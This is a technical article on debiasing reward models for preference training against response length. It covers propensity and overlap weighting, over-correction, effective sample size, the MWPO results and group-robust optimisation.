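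**Better answers are longer.** Raters ignore length in this example, and an unweighted reward model would correctly learn 2q. Weighting assumes that length predicts the label only because raters like length. Here length predicts the label because better answers tend to be longer, so the weights subtract 0.99z to correct for a preference that no rater had. Raters choose the better response 88% of the time whether it is longer or shorter, but the weighted reward model gives it a lead of 2.99 points when it is shorter and only 1.01 when it is longer.

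This is over-correction, because the raters never penalised length. The over-correction grows as quality and length become more strongly correlated. If the better response were longer in 95% of pairs, its lead in those pairs would fall to 0.32 points. With finer grades of quality, such a reward model could rank a short answer above a slightly better long one.

**Quality and length are independent given the label.** Suppose the winner is the better response 88% of the time and, independently, the longer one 60% of the time. The log-odds from quality and from length then add up. The log-odds from length alone are exactly the part to remove, and the weighted reward model learns 2q.

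Quality and length could be independent given the label if a developer decided in advance which response should win, then set its quality and length by two unrelated random processes. When raters compare two responses, however, quality and length come first and the label depends on them. The raters' choice therefore links quality and length given the label, even if the two were unrelated before. When raters like length, 85% of the worse responses that win are longer, compared with 57% of the better ones, because a worse response usually needs some other advantage to win. Quality and length could still be independent given the label, but only if an existing link between them happened to offset the one that the raters' choice creates.

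A related problem comes from mixed features, which Puli and colleagues handle in a second step after weighting. In one of their examples, a mixed feature equals the label minus the nuisance, plus noise. The nuisance alone does not predict the label in the weighted data, but it makes the mixed feature more informative, so the best predictor still uses the nuisance. Their second step therefore requires that the nuisance add no information about the label once the classifier's internal representation is known. This would not fix the example in which better answers are longer. In the weighted data, length predicts the winner even among pairs with the same q, so a representation that captured only quality would fail the requirement.

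### Over-correction in existing reward models

Reward models trained on data curated to remove length preferences already show over-correction, although their developers did not use surface propensities. *One Bias After Another* tested five models on school mathematics problems with three kinds of answer: a correct one averaging 171 words, an incorrect one averaging 184, and a longer version of the correct one averaging 477. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whichever version of the correct answer it scores.

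All five models showed a significant difference. An older model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when that answer was verbose, and performed no better than chance when the answer was concise. Several newer models did the opposite, sometimes ranking a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. This test measures over-correction more directly than accuracy on conflicting pairs does, because the correct answer keeps its content while its length changes. The longer versions could still be harder to follow, so some of the penalty on them might reflect a loss of clarity.

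### Mean bias and correlation with quality

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyze how preference training comes to rely on spurious features. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but their equations also cover the Bradley-Terry loss. They divide the features of a response into core features, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, which do not. They approximate the loss for small score differences to solve for the coefficients that training would reach with unlimited data.

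With one quality feature and one length feature, both coded as +1 or −1, their solution reduces to

length coefficient = 2 × (m_z − C × m_q) / (1 − C²)

Here m_z is the average of the length feature with each pair ordered so that the chosen response comes first, and m_q is the same average for quality. C is the average product of the two features, which is positive when better responses tend to be longer.

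Reliance on length can therefore come from two sources. The first is m_z, which Moya and colleagues call the mean spurious bias and which is positive whenever longer responses win more often. The second is the correlation between core and spurious features, which gives length some of the credit that belongs to quality. This correlation can produce a non-zero length coefficient even if longer responses win exactly half the time.

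Inverse-propensity weighting can remove only the mean bias. It sets m_z to zero, which leaves −2 × C × m_q / (1 − C²), with C and m_q now calculated on the weighted pairs. C is positive when better responses are still longer after weighting, which makes the remaining coefficient negative and so penalizes length. C is negative when raters like length, which leaves some of the length bonus in place, and zero when quality and length are independent given the label. The last row of the table shows this pattern. The formula gives the correct signs but underestimates the sizes, because score differences of 2 or 3 points are too large for the approximation. It gives −0.44 in the example where the exact coefficient is −0.99.

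By the same formula, weighting can give a length bias to a reward model that had none. When better answers are longer but raters ignore length, m_z is 0.457 before weighting, C is 0.6 and m_q is 0.762. C times m_q is also 0.457, so the two sources cancel and the length coefficient is zero. Weighting removes only one of the sources, so the coefficient is no longer zero.

Moya and colleagues prove that the spurious coefficients are "generically" non-zero, meaning that exact cancellation requires a special combination of values. That combination occurs in the ordinary situation where raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and judge only quality, and the reward model can represent quality. The full logistic loss then has its minimum at a length coefficient of zero.

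But training may stop well before that minimum. The first step moves each coefficient in proportion to its mean difference, so if longer responses win more often, the reward model starts to reward length immediately. In a simulation with 10,000 pairs and raters who judged only quality, the spurious coefficients overshot their predicted size, then shrank slowly, and were still too large after 15,000 steps. This is consistent with the model learning spurious features early and unlearning them slowly. Weighting would prevent the early move towards length, but as the quality coefficient grew, a positive C would push the length coefficient below zero.

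*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different weighting scheme, one for teaching new facts to a language model. It takes pairs in which both responses give the same facts, reverses their labels, and weights them so that the average style difference over the whole dataset is zero at the start of training. According to its appendix, style can still leak in through correlation after the average is cancelled, so the method depends on keeping training short.

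Adding more pairs from the same source does not solve the problem either. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same group, reports neural-network experiments in which the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. Accuracy on test pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed at about 25%.

Moya and colleagues instead propose tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses that differ in spurious features and labels them at random. Since quality is the same on both sides, these pairs penalize only the spurious coefficients. They tested this on a small language model recommending one of two hotels, with details such as building age and lobby size as the spurious features. Tie training raised accuracy with the correlation reversed from 64.2% to 86.7%, while ordinary test accuracy stayed at about 92%. In *Selective Tie Learning* (2026),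 Moya, Matlia and colleagues later found that accuracy depends on which ties are used. On a similar hotel task, 500 ties with large score gaps gave 92.1% accuracy on reversed correlations, while 500 random ties gave 74.6%.

Ties can shrink a spurious coefficient whether it comes from the mean or from correlation. They can do this even for features that nobody has named or measured, as long as the tied responses differ in those features. But the developer must know which responses are equally good. The hotel experiments had a formula for quality, which ordinary preference data lack.

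### Propensities that control for quality

Weighting can be repaired in a similar way, by estimating the effect of length at fixed quality. The developer fits a regression with both variables,

P(first response wins) = σ(αq + γz)

and builds the weights from the length term alone. A pair that the first response wins gets a weight of 0.5 / σ(γz), and one that it loses gets 0.5 / σ(−γz). By the weight-ratio formula, this subtracts γz from the best score difference. The regression gives a γ of 1 when raters like length, 0 when better answers are merely longer, and 0.41 when quality and length are independent given the label. The weighted optimum is then 2q in all three examples. When γ is 0, every pair gets the same weight, which is correct because there is no length preference to remove.

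A variant computes each pair's weight from two probabilities given by the fitted regression. If the first response won, the weight is σ(αq), its probability of winning with the length term set to zero, divided by the full probability σ(αq + γz). If it lost, the weight is σ(−αq) divided by σ(−αq − γz). The ratio between the two possible weights is the same, so the optimum does not change, but the weights now average 1 for every combination of quality and length. This keeps the original mix of pairs, which helps when the reward model cannot fit all of them perfectly.

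The balance check also has to change, because with these weights the longer response should win as often as its quality alone would justify. In the example where better answers are longer, that is 73% of the time. Forcing this figure to 50% would bring back the over-correction.

Chatbot Arena added this kind of regression to its chatbot rankings in August 2024, as Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. An ordinary ranking gives each chatbot one Bradley-Terry coefficient. This one adds coefficients for differences in answer length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. It measures each length difference relative to the total length of the two answers. Length was the dominant style feature. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.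 According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the style-controlled ranking has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) takes a similar approach to comparisons judged by a language model. It fits a regression that includes length, then predicts each model's win rate with the length difference set to zero. The resulting scores correlated at 0.98 with the Chatbot Arena ranking.

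These methods use the chatbot's identity as a measure of quality. A developer could do the same with preference pairs whose source models are known, using only the style coefficients to set the weights. But a chatbot's coefficient reflects only its average quality. If its longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient also captures that difference in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which could make an answer both longer and better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to a French chatbot arena, similarly warns that the adjusted coefficient "should not be read as pure skill". Arena's *Sentiment Control*, which adjusts for tone, has the same limitation, because better answers may also have a more positive tone.

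The repair's main weakness is that it needs a good quality measure, and an imperfect one helps surprisingly little. In the example where better answers are longer, a measure that is right for 80% of pairs and makes its errors at random gives an estimated γ of 0.81 instead of 0, so the repair removes less than a fifth of the original 0.99 penalty. With a measure that is right for 95% of pairs, γ is still 0.41. Length continues to predict the label because it helps to identify the pairs where the measure is wrong. A language model used as the measure could cause the opposite problem if it favours long answers, because some of the raters' length preference would then count as quality.

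In some datasets, weighting pairs would leave the reward model little to learn from, even with a perfect measure. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of having people assess quality, the output designed to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons. People preferred that output 66.9% of the time. If they judged quality alone, the log-odds of preferring it would be 0.70, and weighting by length would reduce this to about 0.01 in nearly every pair.

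The researchers then regenerated the outputs so that the longer one in each pair became the shorter one, and asked the annotators to judge them again. They concluded that this still could not separate length bias from quality, because a longer output may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting an output to a target length may change more than its length. When answers can be verified, as in mathematics and code, the developer can at least control for correctness.

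### Whether length is spurious at all

The repair also requires developers to decide what counts as quality. If a longer answer wins because it contains more information, a developer could treat that information as part of the answer's quality or as part of the length effect. Researchers disagree about which to choose, and the estimated γ depends on the choice.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length is a proxy for something else. They split response quality into desirability, which covers length-independent properties such as correctness and consistency, and information mass, which tends to grow with length. They measure information mass as conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the response is given the prompt.

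To test this, they had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then used GPT-4 to compare these answers with its normal ones. Answers repeated three times were three times as long but contained no new information, and their win rate fell below 50%. Answers padded with unrelated details also lost most comparisons. When the instructions changed only the level of detail, detailed answers beat normal ones, which beat concise ones. So length alone did not win comparisons, at least when added in the crude ways they tested.

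These experiments do not show that the additional information was useful, because entropy measures unpredictability and the judge was a language model that may overvalue detail. An example from Hu and colleagues suggests that it does. When judging answers to the question of whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 favoured one with hundreds of words of reasoning, while people favoured a shorter one. Hu and colleagues also conclude that a fair evaluation should compare answers of similar length, which removes some of the variation in information that they count as quality.

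Zhao and colleagues treat the preference for length mainly as an error. They say that human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs and that reward models exploit this regardless of quality. They fitted a flexible curve to reward as a function of length, and found that reward rises steeply among short responses, then levels off, and in some cases declines slightly. This does not settle the dispute, because useful information could follow the same curve, since very short answers often omit something important and very long ones have little left to add.

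Their debiased reward model became less accurate on aligned pairs and more accurate on conflicting ones, which they interpret as a sign that it had stopped using length as a shortcut. Over-correction would produce the same changes. When better answers are longer and raters ignore length, weighting also makes the reward model less confident on aligned pairs and more confident on conflicting ones, even though the original model wasn't using length as a shortcut.

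*One Bias After Another* avoids part of the disagreement by requiring only that verbosity not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer over a right one. It accepts that length bias is more than a spurious correlation, and it does not require reward models to be neutral about length in general. This narrower standard works well for mathematics, where padding does not change whether the answer is correct. It offers less guidance for open questions, where the extra words may be why one response is better, or for prompts that ask for a long answer.

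## Extreme weights and the variance they cause

With unlimited data, a flexible reward model's best score difference depends only on the ratio between a pair's two possible weights, but with a finite dataset the size of the weights matters too. If conflicting pairs are rare at some length gap, each gets a large weight, and a handful of pairs can determine what the reward model learns about that gap. Anything accidental about those pairs, including labelling mistakes, then has a large effect on what the model learns.

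### Effective sample size

Suppose each pair i contributes a noisy quantity xᵢ, such as whether a reward model ranks it correctly, and the noise has the same variance s² for every pair. The weighted average Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ has variance s² × Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)², while an unweighted average of n pairs has variance s² / n. Equating the two gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted pairs that would give the same variance. The formula, which goes back to Leslie Kish's work on surveys, divides the number of pairs, n, by the design effect, the factor by which uneven weights inflate the variance. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistics language R, gives Kish's design effect as 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean.

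With one binary feature and a share p of aligned pairs, the stabilised weights are 0.5/p for aligned pairs and 0.5/(1 − p) for conflicting ones. Then

Σ wᵢ = n

Σ wᵢ² = n × [0.25/p + 0.25/(1 − p)] = n / [4p(1 − p)]

n_eff = 4p(1 − p) × n

For 1,000 pairs, this gives:

| Share of aligned pairs | Weight of a conflicting pair | Effective sample size | Standard error of a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
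| 60% | 1.25 | 960 | 1.6 points |
| 90% | 5 | 360 | 2.6 points |
| 99% | 50 | 40 | 7.9 points |

Weighting to correct the length imbalances that Singhal and colleagues measured, from 55.7% to 63.1%, would reduce the effective sample size by only 1% to 7% if length were a binary feature. The loss becomes serious when surface features predict the label much better in some strata than overall.

Effective sample size is only a guide to the noise in reward-model training, because some pairs contribute more noise than others. A pair that the model already ranks confidently and correctly has a small gradient, whatever its weight. Effective sample size also does not measure bias.

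### Strata where the shorter response never wins

Positivity requires every stratum to have a non-zero probability of both labels. Suppose 100 pairs have length gaps above 500 words and the longer response won all of them. The observed propensity is 1, so each pair gets a weight of 0.5. Their total weight falls from 100 to 50, but all of it still favours the longer response. No choice of positive weights can balance this stratum, because it contains no pairs in which the shorter response won.

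A logistic surface model can hide the problem because it never predicts a probability of exactly 1. Instead, it extrapolates from smaller gaps and produces ordinary-looking weights. Counting the conflicting pairs in each stratum reveals the problem, as does checking the average weight, which would be about 0.5 here instead of 1.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish random from structural violations of positivity. In a random violation, both outcomes are possible but one is missing or scarce by chance. If the shorter response has a 2% chance of winning each pair, a stratum of 100 pairs will contain no pairs that it wins in 13% of datasets, and collecting more pairs would fix this. In a structural violation, the missing outcome cannot occur, as when a developer creates every rejected response by cutting the chosen one short. More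 pairs from the same process would never include a shorter winner, so the developer would need a different source of pairs.

In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state a different positivity condition for preference data. They treat the prompt and responses as the treatment and the label as the outcome, so their condition concerns which combinations of response features occur. If two features are perfectly correlated, no method can separate their effects on the label, and if the correlation is strong but imperfect, reliable estimates need far more data.

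A dataset can satisfy the condition on labels and still come close to violating the condition on features. In *JudgmentBench*, the output designed to be better was almost always the longer one, but people preferred it only about two-thirds of the time. Length-based weights would be about 0.75 and 1.5, which would leave an effective sample size of 89% of the original. Nobody could tell from such moderate weights that length and quality are almost impossible to separate in this dataset.

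### How the second moment enters a learning bound

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, bound how far a model's weighted error on the training data can fall below its true error on the target distribution. They assume known weights that average 1 and an error between 0 and 1 for each example. For a finite set of candidate models, the following holds for all of them at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

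target error ≤ weighted training error + √(2 × E[w²] × L / n) + 2 × M × L / (3n)

Here E[w²] is the second moment of the weights (their average square), M is the largest possible weight, n is the number of examples, and L is the log of the number of candidate models divided by δ. The proof uses Bernstein's inequality, which bounds the deviation of an average using the variance and largest value of its terms. The variance of a weighted error is at most E[w²].

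When the weights average 1, the effective sample size n_eff is n / E[w²], so the square-root term is √(2L / n_eff). Uneven weights therefore loosen this part of the bound as much as shrinking the dataset to n_eff examples would. The bound covers ranking errors, which are 0 or 1, but not the Bradley-Terry loss, which has no upper limit unless the scores are bounded.

Ackermann and colleagues give a bound for reward models in which every term is proportional to the largest weight. Their bound is simpler than that of Cortes and colleagues but more pessimistic. If a few pairs have the largest weight, 25, and the second moment of the weights is 2.2, the Ackermann bound is 25 times as wide as with equal weights, while the square-root term in the Cortes bound is only 1.5 times as large.

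Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the dependence on the second moment is not just a product of their proof method. Under mild conditions, there is a fixed positive probability that some model's weighted training error differs from its target error by at least √((E[w²] − 1) / (4n)).

Requiring the weights to have a finite second moment is less strict than requiring them to have a maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, illustrates this with two bell curves that have the same width and slightly different centres. Their density ratio grows without limit in the tail, but examples there are so rare that the second moment stays finite. Cortes and colleagues show that learning is still possible in such cases, although their error bound shrinks more slowly with dataset size n, as n^(−3/8) instead of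 n^(−1/2).

Length weights can fall on either side of this line. At a gap where the surface log-odds are s, the average squared weight is (1 + cosh s) / 2, which grows exponentially with the gap. Suppose again that each extra 100 words adds 0.4 to the log-odds, and that length gaps follow a double-exponential distribution, which has more very large gaps than a bell curve. The effective sample size is then 91% of the dataset when the average gap is 100 words and 53% when it is 200 words. At 250 words, the second moment of the weights becomes infinite. If the gaps followed a bell curve with the same 250-word average, the effective sample size would be 63%, so the variance of the weights depends more on the long tail of the length distribution than on the typical pair.

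Cortes and colleagues found a similar threshold in a toy classification task. When the training data were 0.75 times as spread out as the target data, weighting worked and the error fell fairly quickly. At 0.3 times, where the second moment of the weights is infinite, the error was still near 50% with 5,000 examples.

### One dataset, several remedies

For example, 1,000 pairs might fall into two strata. In 900 pairs with moderate length gaps, the longer response wins 60% of the time. In 100 pairs with very large gaps, it wins 98 times and loses twice. In the 900-pair stratum, full inverse-propensity weights are 0.83 for pairs the longer response wins and 1.25 for pairs it loses. In the 100-pair stratum, they are 0.51 and 25.

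| Treatment | Effective sample size | Weighted share aligned, 900-pair stratum | Weighted share aligned, 100-pair stratum | Total weight in the 100-pair stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 1,000 | 60% | 98% | 10% |
| Full weights | 452 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Clipping at 5 | 910 | 50% | 83% | 6% |
| Square root of the weights | 951 | 55% | 88% | 8% |
| Trimming the 100-pair stratum | 864 | 50% | none left | 0% |
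| Merging the strata | 924 | 46% | 97% | 8% |
| Overlap weights | 872 | 50% | 50% | 1% |

Full weights balance both strata, but the two conflicting pairs in the 100-pair stratum, each with a weight of 25, account for 56% of the sum of squared weights. If raters mislabel 1% of pairs at random, about half of the conflicting pairs in that stratum are mistakes, compared with 1.5% in the other stratum. Inverse-propensity weighting therefore gives its largest weights to the pairs most likely to be mislabeled.

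Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. It leaves the most bias where the surface pattern is strongest. A limit of 5 doubles the effective sample size, but the aligned pairs in the 100-pair stratum still have a total weight of 50, against 10 for the two conflicting pairs. At these gaps, a reward model that used only length would still score the longer response higher by log 5, or 1.61 points, compared with 3.89 points without weights.

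In the toy task, Cortes and colleagues saw no change from clipping until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expect clipping to be more useful when large weights come from estimation errors than when they are correct.

**Flattening.** Ackermann and colleagues flatten their weights by raising them to a power below 1. For inverse-propensity weights, the weight-ratio identity implies that a power of 0.5 removes half of the surface log-odds at every length gap. Unlike clipping, flattening leaves some bias in both strata.

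Self-normalised weights are the original weights divided by their sum. Cortes and colleagues show that they stay close to the original weights when the second moment is finite, but weighted averages that use them are slightly biased. Normalisation stabilises estimates such as weighted validation accuracy, which could otherwise exceed 100% if the sample happened to contain too many heavily weighted pairs. It does not change the effective sample size or where the training loss reaches its minimum, because it divides every weight by the same number.

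Normalising weights within each training batch implicitly clips large weights, and clips them more when the batch is smaller. In a batch of 64, one pair with a weight of 25 raises the sum of the weights to about 85, so dividing by the batch average reduces that pair's weight to about 19. In a batch of 8, the same pair's weight falls to about 6.

**Trimming** deletes pairs whose propensities are too close to 0 or 1. This changes the target distribution, as Liu, Wang and colleagues emphasise, whereas clipping keeps the original target but adds bias. After trimming, the data no longer show how raters treat very large length gaps, so the reward model has to extrapolate from moderate ones.

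Trimming must remove both the aligned and the conflicting pairs in a stratum. Deleting only the two heavily weighted conflicting pairs would raise the effective sample size to 937, but it would leave 98 aligned pairs with no conflicting pairs to balance them, causing more bias than any other treatment here.

The cutoff also affects how much data remains. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, cite an example in which keeping only propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 removed 90% of the sample. When Wang and colleagues built a length-only comparison for their own method, their formula gave very large weights to some of the 74,508 pairs. They therefore reweighted only the middle of the distribution and gave the rest a weight of 1, which kept every pair but left any length bias at extreme gaps uncorrected.

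Merging the two strata gives 638 aligned pairs with a weight of 0.78 and 362 conflicting pairs with a weight of 1.38. This balances the total weight of aligned and conflicting pairs, but leaves each original stratum unbalanced. Pairs that prefer the shorter response now have 54% of the weight at moderate length gaps, while pairs that prefer the longer one still have 97% at large gaps.

Cortes and colleagues tested a related method that sorts examples by weight, divides them into groups and gives each example its group's average weight. Using more groups reduces bias but increases variance, so they chose the number by cross-validation. In the toy task, this method learned faster than full weighting. With one group for the aligned pairs and one for the conflicting pairs, it would give the same weights as merging the strata.

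### Overlap weights

An overlap weight is one minus the surface propensity of the observed label. In the 900-pair stratum, aligned pairs get a weight of 0.4 and conflicting pairs get 0.6. In the 100-pair stratum, the weights are 0.02 and 0.98. No weight can exceed 1, so rare conflicting pairs never dominate. Overlap weighting balances the 100-pair stratum mainly by reducing the weights of the 98 aligned pairs, whereas inverse-propensity weighting mainly increases the weights of the two conflicting pairs.

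Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky place both methods in one family. Let e be the probability that the first response wins given the feature difference d. Any weights of the form

h(d) / e if the first response wins, and h(d) / (1 − e) if it loses

balance the two outcomes at every value of d. The function h determines how much each feature difference counts. Setting h to a constant gives inverse-propensity weights, while h = e(1 − e) gives overlap weights, which are 1 − e after a win and e after a loss.

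The ratio between a pair's two possible weights is (1 − e) / e for any h, because h cancels. By the weight-ratio identity, a fully flexible reward model therefore learns the same score differences with overlap weights as with inverse-propensity weights, so overlap weights do not prevent over-correction. If better answers are longer and raters ignore length, both schemes give the reward model the same unwarranted length penalty.

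The 100-pair stratum has 10% of the total weight under inverse-propensity weighting but 0.9% under overlap weighting. Among all weights that balance both strata, overlap weights give the largest effective sample size, 872, which is the sum of the strata's separate effective sample sizes (864 and 8). Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky prove the corresponding result for treatment effects, that overlap weights give the smallest large-sample variance of any balancing weights if outcomes are equally noisy in both groups.

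They also prove that the balance is exact when the propensities come from a logistic model. For preference pairs, this means the weighted average length difference between chosen and rejected responses is exactly zero in the data used to fit the surface model. With cross-fitting, the balance is only approximate. If the logistic curve has the wrong shape, the average can be zero while individual strata remain unbalanced.

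An overlap weight also equals the strength of the pair's unweighted gradient in a reward model that has learned only the surface pattern. If length alone predicts the preference in a pair with 98% confidence, the pair gets a weight of 0.02, because such a model would have almost nothing left to learn from it.

Overlap weights limit the damage from a badly calibrated surface model, though they do not correct the calibration. Suppose the model estimates that the shorter response wins 1% of the time in the 100-pair stratum instead of 2%. The two conflicting pairs then carry 67% of the stratum's weight under both inverse-propensity and overlap weighting, so both schemes overcorrect by the same amount. But the stratum makes up 14% of the total weight with inverse-propensity weights and only 0.7% with overlap weights.

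The low emphasis is a drawback when the reward model has limited capacity or training stops early. Pairs with very large length gaps then have little influence on what it learns, although best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning may later produce responses with such gaps. In medicine, Lu and colleagues recommend looking closely at the overlap between groups when the two kinds of weights give very different estimates. A developer could make a similar comparison by training one reward model with each scheme and checking how their scores change with length. Undersampling the aligned pairs is another way to avoid large weights.

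### MWPO: an overlap weight with a hand-set slope

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, use what is in effect an overlap weight to train language models on preference pairs. Their method adds weights to the DPO loss. The length weight is

σ(λ × (rejected length − chosen length))

where λ sets how quickly the weight changes with each token. Consider a logistic surface model in which every extra token adds λ to the log-odds of winning. It gives the observed label a probability of σ(λ × (chosen length − rejected length)), and one minus that probability is the MWPO length weight. The paper does not derive the weight from propensities or estimate λ from the labels. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.01 because most length gaps in their data lie between −500 and 500 tokens, a range over which the weight varies usefully.

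Setting λ to 0.01 implies a strong surface pattern, in which a response that is 100 tokens longer wins 73% of the time and one that is 300 tokens longer wins 95%. If the true pattern is weaker, the length weight alone subtracts more than the surface log-odds.

The full method also uses a reward weight, σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where r is the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities. This weight favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The combined weight is

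(reward weight)^α × (length weight)^(1 − α)

with α between 0 and 1. Training treats the combined weight as a constant when it computes gradients. For a flexible model, setting the expected gradient on a pair to zero then gives

best Δ = log[p / (1 − p)] / (1 − α) − λ × (first length − second length)

where p is the probability that raters prefer the first response. The reward weight magnifies the raters' log-odds, including any part that comes from liking length, while the length weight subtracts a fixed amount per token.

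#### Results

Xu and colleagues tested four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they trained Mistral-7B on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs and evaluated it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. GPT-4 compared its answers with those of a GPT-4 model, and the win rates were adjusted for length.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|
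| Before preference training | 8.4% | 914 |
| DPO | 15.1% | 1,719 |
| R-DPO (subtracts a fixed penalty per token) | 17.4% | 1,335 |
| SimPO (averages the reward over tokens) | 20.8% | 2,070 |
| WPO (weights pairs by their current probability) | 23.5% | 1,720 |
| MWPO | 23.8% | 1,557 |

The paper gives these lengths in tokens, but they are probably characters. It lists a 46-word answer as 480 tokens, and it gives the mean answer length of the same small Qwen model before preference training as 1,106 in one place and 254 in another. MWPO's answers were 9.4% shorter than DPO's, whichever unit the paper used.

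MWPO also beat DPO on the other three models, with shorter answers each time. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate rose from 43.1% to 49.5%, this time with DeepSeek-v3 as the judge. Results on other tasks were mixed. With MWPO instead of DPO, the Mistral model scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (50.5% compared with 46.1%), but lower on the GSM8K mathematics problems (30.0% compared with 33.1%).

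These headline results reflect the combined effect of the length weight and the reward weight. WPO nearly matched MWPO's win rate without any length weight, so much of the gain over DPO could come from other kinds of weighting. To separate the two effects, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral with each weight alone, using a method that needs fewer computing resources because it updates only a small set of added parameters.

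With only the length weight, answers were more than 20% shorter than DPO's at every strength tested. The length-controlled win rate beat DPO's at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the answers were too brief and left out key information. With only the reward weight, the win rate was always higher than DPO's, but the answers were also longer, and their length increased with the strength of the weight. This fits the formula for the best Δ, in which a larger α magnifies any preference for length that the labels contain.

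A separate experiment supports the idea that length bias in the data drives answer length. The researchers trained the Qwen model with ordinary DPO on a dataset in which the chosen responses are generally shorter, then repeated the training with all the labels reversed. Mean answer length fell by 112 from 254 in the original run and rose by 115 in the reversed one.

#### Failure at high strength

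The clearest evidence of over-correction comes from varying λ in the full method on the Qwen model. Ordinary DPO scored 11.17% on this model, with a mean length of 1,871.

| λ | Implied chance that a response 100 tokens longer wins | Length-controlled win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 62% | 11.21% | 1,839 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 12.87% | 1,656 |
| 0.025 | 92% | 9.75% | 1,326 |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 1.72% | 227 |

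With λ at 0.05, the win rate was below the 4.81% that the model scored before preference training. At this setting, the length weight is 0.007 for a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer and 0.993 for one whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter. Training almost ignores the first pair and relies mostly on examples in which the shorter response was chosen. Every weight is still below 1, so bounded weights can cause severe over-correction if their slope is too steep. Xu and colleagues set λ by hand and list their manual settings as a limitation, whereas fitting a logistic surface model would estimate the slope from the labels.

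## Objectives that protect the worst-off group of pairs

Developers calculate propensity weights and overlap weights before training, using a model of how surface features predict the label. If that model is wrong, training does not correct the weights. Group-robust objectives instead set the weights during training, using the reward model's current loss on each group of pairs.

The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues adapted to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all pairs. Group DRO looks for the reward model r that solves

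minimise over r: max over groups g of L_g(r)

where L_g is the average loss of the pairs in group g. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A low maximum therefore guarantees a low average loss for any mix of the same groups, which is why the method counts as robust to changes in distribution.

### Building the groups

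In Sagawa and colleagues' image tasks, each group combines a label with a misleading attribute. For example, two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. If the two responses in each preference pair are in random order, the pairs also seem to form four groups, because the first response can be longer or shorter and can win or lose.

The order of the two responses doesn't matter, which reduces the number of groups to two. If the first response is longer and wins, swapping the two gives a pair whose first response is shorter and loses, but the chosen and rejected responses stay the same, and so does the Bradley-Terry loss. The two groups are therefore aligned pairs, in which the longer response wins, and conflicting pairs, in which the shorter one wins. A third group can hold pairs whose responses are about the same length, such as those whose word counts differ by less than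 10%.

Group DRO needs a group label for every training pair but not for the responses that the reward model later scores. A word count is enough to group pairs by length, whereas grouping photographs by background requires someone to record the background of each one.

### How training sets the weights

Each group has a weight q_g, and the weights sum to 1. A training step updates the weights and then the reward model:

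1. Multiply each q_g by exp(η × L_g), where η is a step size, and divide the results by their sum.
2. Take a gradient step on the reward model to reduce Σ q_g × L_g.

Suppose the average loss is 0.40 for aligned pairs and 1.10 for conflicting pairs, both weights start at 0.5, and η is 1. The products are 0.5 × e^0.40 = 0.75 and 0.5 × e^1.10 = 1.50. Dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.33 and 0.67. With 600 aligned and 400 conflicting pairs, each conflicting pair now counts three times as much as an aligned one, compared with 1.5 times under inverse-propensity weighting.

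If the gradient step changes the losses to 0.50 and 0.90, the next update gives weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The conflicting group gains weight even though its loss has fallen, because the update multiplies the previous weights. The weights settle when the group losses are equal, or when one group has all the weight and still has the highest loss. In practice η is much smaller, so that one unusual batch cannot change the weights sharply. With η at 0.01, the first update would give 0.498 and 0.502.

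Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained only on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings. Their version shifts weight between groups gradually. For convex losses, they prove that its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in ordinary training.

### The adjustment for small groups

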